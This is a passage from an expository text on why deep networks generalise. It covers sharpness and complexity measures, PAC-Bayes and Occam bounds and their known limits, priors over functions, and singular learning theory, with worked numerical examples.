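A low correlation for a measure that combines sharpness and complexity can mean that the two explain little, or that the formula combines them badly. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, separate these possibilities by keeping sharpness and complexity as two numbers for each network. If network A is lower than network B on both, then A should have the smaller generalisation gap under any formula that increases with each. They count how often this prediction is wrong, leaving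 out pairs in which one network is flatter but more complex, because the prediction would then depend on the formula. An error rate near 50% would mean that the two numbers are uninformative.

They tried sixteen combinations of four sharpness measures and four complexity measures on networks trained with many different settings. All four sharpness measures scale the disturbance to the size of each weight. Two measure the curvature at the minimum, and the other two measure the change in loss under disturbances of a fixed relative size. In the main results this size is 0.5, so the noise typically changes a weight by about half its value.

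The table shows wrong-ordering rates for two complexity measures. The function norm is the size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each example's mean score. It depends only on the function the network computes, so changing coordinates does not affect it.

| Networks | Parameter norm, curvature at the minimum | Parameter norm, noise of 0.5 | Function norm, curvature at the minimum | Function norm, noise of 0.5 |
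|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18, no batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, no batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Eight groups pooled, two optimisers | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |

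For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, measuring the effect of larger noise instead of the curvature cuts the rate from 49.5% to 3.4%. Whether the curvature was averaged or taken in the steepest direction mattered much less than the size of the disturbance. This fits Neyshabur and colleagues' 2017 point that low sharpness is evidence of generalisation only if the noise is large compared with the weights.

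The gain does not extend to WideResNet without batch normalisation, where every combination has a high error rate. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether this case needs better measures or a further factor. When they pooled different architectures and optimisers, the parameter norm performed much worse than the function norm. The parameter norm often worked well within a single architecture, perhaps because training with weight decay keeps the layers balanced, so the rescaling problem rarely arises.

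The low rates cannot be compared directly with the correlations of Jiang and colleagues, because the count excludes every pair in which the two numbers disagree. Trying sixteen combinations on the same networks also makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. But the function norm with large noise performs well in six of the seven rows, so the result does not depend on choosing a different combination each time.

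Another concern is that Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss, which for a classifier usually means cross-entropy. Scaling up a network's outputs leaves its error rate unchanged but raises the cross-entropy of its test mistakes without limit. Because the function norm measures the size of those outputs, the norm may partly predict how confident a network's mistakes are rather than how many it makes. A bound on the error rate, which is a bounded loss, covers only the number of mistakes.

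### When flatness does guarantee a small gap

The PAC-Bayes guarantee does not depend on these correlations, but it needs both low sharpness and a small KL divergence. Guaranteeing generalisation from low sharpness alone requires assumptions about the data.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study whether a network with the lowest possible trace, or close to it, must generalise. Because of rescaling, a particular value of the trace doesn't guarantee generalisation. In their setting, a multi-index model, the correct output depends on only a few directions of a Gaussian input. A two-layer network with at least as many hidden units as training examples is trained on this model's data with squared error. Such a network can fit the training data perfectly in many ways, some of which generalise badly.

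For these networks, rescaling each hidden unit to minimise the trace makes the trace roughly proportional to a norm. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight u, and the input has d dimensions. Multiplying the incoming weights by s and dividing the outgoing weight by s makes the unit's share of the trace roughly proportional to s² + du²/s². The minimum over s is proportional to √d · |u|. The lowest trace for the whole network is therefore roughly proportional to √d times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights, so the flattest network is the one with the smallest sum, and sharpness and complexity are not separate factors in this setting.

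Vardhan and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network fits the data with hidden units pointing in the wrong directions, its trace is at least about √n times the lowest possible trace, even after the best rescaling. With n = 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that every network within a constant factor of the lowest trace has a population loss that shrinks as n grows. This second result requires little label noise and a network that can represent the true function closely.

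These results show that a link between flatness and generalisation can hold despite the rescaling objection, but only for the flattest solutions. Nobody knows the lowest possible trace for a large network on real data, so this condition is hard to check in practice. The result also does not hold for all data. Vardhan and colleagues cite two constructions, by Wen and colleagues in 2023 and Schliserman and colleagues in 2025, in which some of the flattest solutions fail to generalise. The proofs for both rely on each input coordinate having only two possible values. The squared error here is unbounded, and the assumption of Gaussian inputs replaces that of a bounded loss.

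Lintilhac and Shaikh's bound for transformers trained on bit strings includes both norm and sharpness. They assume that both are smaller in the trained network than in their hand-built one, because training to minimise a weighted sum of the two could lower one while raising the other. The assumption held in their experiments, where both were about a hundred times smaller in the trained networks.

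Their bound also predicts which functions are hard to learn. They write the target as a sum of ω parity terms, each of which depends on whether the number of ones among D chosen bits is even. Their upper limit on the hand-built network's sharpness grows in proportion to ωD³, so doubling the number of bits per term multiplies it by eight. This prediction compares tasks, whereas the large comparisons above rank networks trained on the same task.

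### Does lowering sharpness reduce the gap?

None of the guarantees establishes what causes a small gap. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that picks the shortest weight vector w for which every training example satisfies a fixed margin condition. If the inputs are bounded and the classes separable, a theorem limits its error rate in terms of the length of w. But the length is informative only because of how the method chose w. Doubling w afterwards changes no prediction, so the error rate stays the same. Similarly, rescaling a ReLU network can raise the ordinary trace of the Hessian a thousandfold without affecting the gap.

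For a rescaling-invariant measure, changing the sharpness usually means changing the function, and the only practical way to do that is to train differently. Any correlation may then come from the training settings. A higher learning rate, for example, might lower sharpness and thereby lower the generalisation gap, or it might lower both separately. To distinguish these cases, Jiang and colleagues scored each measure from 0 to 1 on how much information it gives about the ordering of gaps once one or two training settings are known. The random-noise measure scored 0.02, and the worst-case measure scaled to each weight scored 0.05, the highest of all the measures. Knowing the true gap to within about 5 percentage points also scored 0.05. The test holds at most two of the seven settings fixed, so the others could still produce the association.

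Training methods that lower sharpness offer more direct but mixed evidence. Sharpness-aware minimisation often improves test accuracy, although some of the flatter minima it finds generalise worse. Cheng and colleagues add that a quantity can be worth penalising during training even if it does not rank finished networks correctly, as with the parameter norm, which weight decay penalises. A quantity may also matter even if penalising it does not help, because, as Jiang and colleagues note, ordinary training may already lower it. The finding that random noise during training barely reduces test error therefore does not rule out a causal role for average sharpness.

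## Do these bounds explain generalisation or justify Occam's razor?

A bound can certify that a network's generalisation gap is small without explaining why. An explanation has to identify a property that keeps the gap small and say why the network has it. In a PAC-Bayes bound that property is a small KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, so an explanation also has to say why training on real data should end near a prior fixed in advance.

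### The case that they do

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds already account for behaviour that seemed to call for new theory. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had proposed that any measure of generalisation must differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones. The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not differ in this way, but the KL divergence was far larger for random labels in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments.

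Wilson's central idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference among models that rules none of them out. His example is a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty of 2^j times the squared coefficient of x^j. A coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x and about a million if it is on x²⁰. The fitted curve is therefore smooth when the data have a simple pattern, but the same polynomial can still pass through every point when the data are pure noise. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior that is narrower for higher powers.

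Wilson also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training, which tightens their bounds. He suggests that as a network grows, the weight settings that fit the data and generalise make up a growing share of all possible settings. In support, he cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and got networks that generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent.

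Wilson's evidence that the bounds are tight is weaker than it looks, because the CIFAR-10 bound he cites, the tightest from Lotfi and colleagues, relies on a prior trained on part of the same data. Their bound without such a prior is more than three times as large. Wilson also leaves open why larger networks favour compressible solutions. The bounds therefore reduce the question of why networks generalise to the narrower question of why trained networks can be compressed.

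### A learnable task on which the bounds must fail

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that PAC-Bayes cannot account for every case of successful learning. In their task, each input is a whole number, and the label is −1 up to an unknown threshold and +1 above it.

The learner can choose any threshold that fits the sample. Its error rate exceeds ε only if the sample misses a stretch of probability ε on one side of the true threshold. With m examples this happens with probability at most 2(1 − ε)^m, so 19 examples give an error rate of at most 1/4 with 99% confidence, whatever the range of the numbers.

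It does make a difference to the KL divergence. Fix a sample size, a learning algorithm and any number N. Livni and Moran prove that for some threshold and some distribution of inputs, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence exceeds N or the population risk exceeds 1/4. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. The proof has four steps:

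1. Suppose the algorithm's prediction at x depends only on the labels and on how many sample points lie below x. Not every algorithm behaves this way, but Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns inside any large enough structure, guarantees a large set of numbers on which it approximately does.
2. Draw inputs uniformly from this set and put the threshold in the middle. A good randomised predictor answers +1 with probability near 0 on the far left and near 1 on the far right. Only m + 1 positions relative to the sample exist, so this probability must jump by roughly 1/m at some sample point.
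3. Move that point to another place between its neighbours, and the jump moves with it. The posterior therefore carries information about which of I possible places the point occupies.
4. No single prior can be close to all I posteriors. For a random place, the KL divergence is, with constant probability, at least about (ln I)/m², ignoring smaller logarithms. It grows without limit as the range of numbers grows.

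The hard distribution depends on the algorithm, so the algorithm must be fixed first. A learner that knew the input distribution in advance could list about 1/ε thresholds that cut it into slices of probability ε. With a uniform prior on that list, the KL divergence would be at most about ln(1/ε).

Livni and Moran say the weak dependence on the range is perhaps the biggest caveat. Even for two examples, their formula guarantees a set with one member only if the range exceeds exp(exp(2.6 × 10¹¹)). If a computer stores the threshold in 64 bits, a uniform prior gives a KL divergence of 44.4. With 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the Langford–Seeger bound is then 5.0%, compared with 0.4% from the direct argument. PAC-Bayes works here, but its bound is looser because the KL divergence grows with the precision of the threshold, even when the task does not need that precision.

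### Samples that were equally likely

VC and Rademacher bounds rely on uniform convergence, which limits the generalisation gap of every model in a set at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter argued that uniform convergence can fail to explain generalisation even if the set contains only the models that training typically produces. They used a linear classifier as an example, and the argument carries over to PAC-Bayes.

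Suppose each input consists of a weak signal, equal to 0.01 times the label (+1 or −1), and a million coordinates of Gaussian noise with variance 0.000002 each. The classifier's weights are the sum of 10,000 training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal adds 1 to the score for the correct label and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 0.2, so the error rate is about three in ten million. On a training input, the score is about 3 because the weights include that input's own noise.

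Reversing the noise in every training input, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a mirrored sample that was exactly as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. But the copy of the original noise in the weights now contributes −2 to the score, making it about −1, so the classifier gets practically every mirrored example wrong.

The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for both samples at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If a posterior has too little noise to change the predictions, its training error on the mirrored sample is 1 while its risk R is tiny, so the Langford–Seeger inequality requires K to be at least ln(1/R). K is the same for the original sample, where the training error is 0 and the bound is 1 − exp(−K). The bound on the risk is therefore at least 1 − R, or more than 99.9999%, even though the risk itself is only R.

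No choice of prior helps, because the argument does not depend on the prior. Training the prior on half of the data does not help either, since the classifier has also memorised the noise in the other half. Adding noise of standard deviation 1 to every weight lowers the floor to 49%, but raises the noisy classifier's risk to 24%. A posterior that keeps the signal weight and drops the memorised noise can have a good bound, but that bound applies to a different classifier.

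Any bound computed from the sample and the model alone has a further limit. In the birthday example, suppose a model fits all 10,000 sampled students. Its predictions might be right for everyone, or the other students' birthdays might be unrelated to them. The risk is 0 in the first case and at least 1/4 in the second, but the sample and the model are the same in both, so any single estimate of the risk must be off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

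Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2024), for models with far more parameters than examples. They also showed that if an algorithm learns certain families of distributions well, no bound, even one designed for that algorithm, can be tight on every distribution.

These results apply to PAC-Bayes bounds whose prior ignores the data distribution. They need not apply when the prior is tailored to the distribution, but choosing such a prior requires knowing something about the distribution. A bound can still be tight for the kinds of data people meet in practice if its prior happens to suit them.

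### Does the bound favour simple models?

Simplicity is the usual candidate for such a prior. The Occam bound is tighter for models with shorter descriptions, but Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the proof does not depend on simplicity, so it does not show that simple models predict better. Few short descriptions exist, so a learner who considers only those searches a small set. Any equally small set fixed in advance gives the same guarantee.

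In Shalizi's example, a learner numbers all possible rules and keeps those with serial number m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, that leaves 1,229 rules. If one of them classifies every example correctly, the union bound implies with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1%, however elaborate the rule.

The bound stays the same if we replace these rules with a table of 1,229 random labellings drawn before the data arrive. In the birthday example, each labelling takes 20,000 bits to write out, so the table avoids the objection that the rules are simple because a short program can compute m^(m^m). But the chance that any of the labellings fits the sample is practically zero. The theorem requires only that the learner fix the prior in advance. It doesn't guarantee that the prior gives much weight to models that fit, which depends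 on the world.

Wilson agrees that any prior gives a valid bound, even one that excludes the truth. He bases his case for simplicity on empirical work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who found that neural networks and real-world data both lean towards low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

That length depends on the programming language. Changing languages alters it by at most the size of a translator between the two, which Wilson puts at kilobytes and considers negligible next to terabytes of data. It is not negligible for MNIST. With 60,000 images, one extra kilobyte raises an error-free network's bound from near 0 to 9%, and ten kilobytes raise it to 61%.

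Shalizi also distinguishes accurate prediction from truth. To justify Occam's razor, one must show why the simpler of the theories that fit the evidence is more likely to be true. But a model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one if the correct one needs more data than are available. A bound on prediction error therefore cannot justify the belief that simpler theories are more often true.

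### Priors over functions

Drawing a network's weights at random many times shows which functions it is most likely to compute. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) does this for a small network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, which can compute nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Some functions appeared again and again, and these were simple in the sense that their lists of outputs compressed well. If all the functions were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no repeats.

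This suggests putting the PAC-Bayes prior on functions instead of weights. Many weight settings compute the same function, and merging them cannot increase the KL divergence. If the learner samples from the prior restricted to functions that fit all the training data, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(U)), where P(U) is the probability that a network with random weights fits that data.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) by treating the networks as infinitely wide, so that their outputs follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that has known formulas. They trained on 10,000 images from each dataset, divided into two classes.

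| Dataset | Convolutional network, test error | Bound | Fully connected network, test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

Dziugaite and Roy's best bound on two-class MNIST was 16.1%, using more than five times as many images as the 13.4% bound. The latter implies that a random network fits the 10,000 labels with a probability of roughly 10^(−620), compared with about 10^(−3,010) for a typical set of random labels.

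These numbers are estimates, not certified bounds, because P(U) is approximated. The bound also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, so applying it to a trained network requires assuming that gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling does. Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement on the small network, but only for variants of gradient descent, because plain gradient descent did not reach zero training error.

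Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, went beyond correlation by changing the prior. In deep networks with tanh units, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained networks with narrower and wider initial weights on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with wider initial weights generalised much worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was complex. Wider initial weights also led to worse results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

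A modest change has large effects because the number of functions of complexity K grows like 2^K. With the narrowest initial weights in the main comparison, the prior probability of each function falls at about the same rate as K increases, so every level of complexity is roughly equally likely. With weights eight times as wide, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this is not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, so a random network almost always computes a complex one.

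This is the strongest evidence here that a prior explains generalisation, since changing the prior changes the result. But every learner does equally badly when averaged over all possible target functions, so the explanation also requires that real data have simple structure. Mingard and colleagues aim to explain why such networks generalise at all, not why one good network beats another.

### Singular learning theory

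In Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, the prior probability of weights whose population risk is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^Λ for small ε, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent Λ is called the learning coefficient. If the excess risk is w² for a single weight w, these weights form an interval of width 2√ε and Λ is 1/2. If the excess risk is w⁴, Λ is 1/4. A weight that does not affect the predictions adds nothing to Λ.

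An ordinary statistical model with d weights and one best setting of the weights has Λ = d/2. Neural networks have many equivalent settings, so their Λ can be much smaller. With ε = 1/n, the complexity term ln(1/v) for the Gibbs posterior is about Λ ln n, so a small Λ gives a small generalisation gap even if d is huge.

Critics object that a small Λ need not mean a simple function. Consider a model with one weight w that predicts

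(1 − w) + w·x⁴ + w(1 − w)²,

and a single training example with input 1 and correct output 1. The model always predicts 1 at w = 0 and predicts x⁴ at w = 1, and both fit the example. The squared training loss is w²(1 − w)⁴. The weights with a loss below 10^(−8) form an interval about 0.0002 wide around 0 and another about 0.02 wide around 1, so a Gibbs posterior with a large λ favours x⁴. Exchanging the constant 1 and x⁴ in the formula makes the constant function the favourite, yet the training loss stays the same at every w. The loss surface alone therefore does not determine whether learning favours simple functions. That also depends on which function each weight setting computes.

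Defenders reply that such formulas are artificial. In a real network, if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value, so functions that need fewer units leave more weights free. Critics accept that Λ is probably related to simplicity in neural networks, but attribute this to the architecture. They add that the theory describes the limit of unlimited data, where classical theory already guarantees generalisation for models with a finite VC dimension. Defenders say the limiting formula's accuracy at realistic sample sizes is an empirical question, and report good agreement in small experiments.

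*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* addresses the last objection with a bound for finite samples. It allows squared error with unbounded noise, provided that the noise is sub-Gaussian and the predictions are bounded. With high probability, the average excess risk under the Gibbs posterior is at most a constant times

(Λ ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀)/n,

where C₀ does not depend on n. If a smaller ReLU network computes the true function, Λ is at most half the number of parameters in that smaller network. Suppose the truth is a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, which has 61 parameters. Then Λ is at most 30.5, even if the trained network has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and over a million parameters.

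The size of the trained network can still matter through C₀. With predictions between −1 and 1, noise with standard deviation 0.1, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the terms without C₀ give a bound of 0.86 at the best λ. Always predicting 0 guarantees an excess risk of at most 1, so the bound is vacuous if C₀ is above about 56. The theorem gives no value for C₀ in neural networks. In the paper's other application, filling in the missing entries of a matrix, the stated limit on the constant grows faster than the number of weights. The result therefore explains how the gap shrinks with more data, but not why it is small for a particular large network.

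### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a bound that explains the gap applies only to new data from the same source as the training data. Suppose a classifier has a 2% error rate on that source, but 10% of its later inputs come from another source. If it gets all of those wrong, its error rate rises to 11.8%. The training data contain no information about the inputs from the other source, so no prior and no amount of data from the original source can rule this out.

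The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a model with a 1% error rate could be wrong every time for a group making up 1% of the population. An error rate also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. If a house catches fire on one day in 10,000, an alarm that never sounds has an error rate of 0.01%. A loss that reflects the harm done by a fire would count that failure properly, but it would need a large upper limit C, which loosens the bound.
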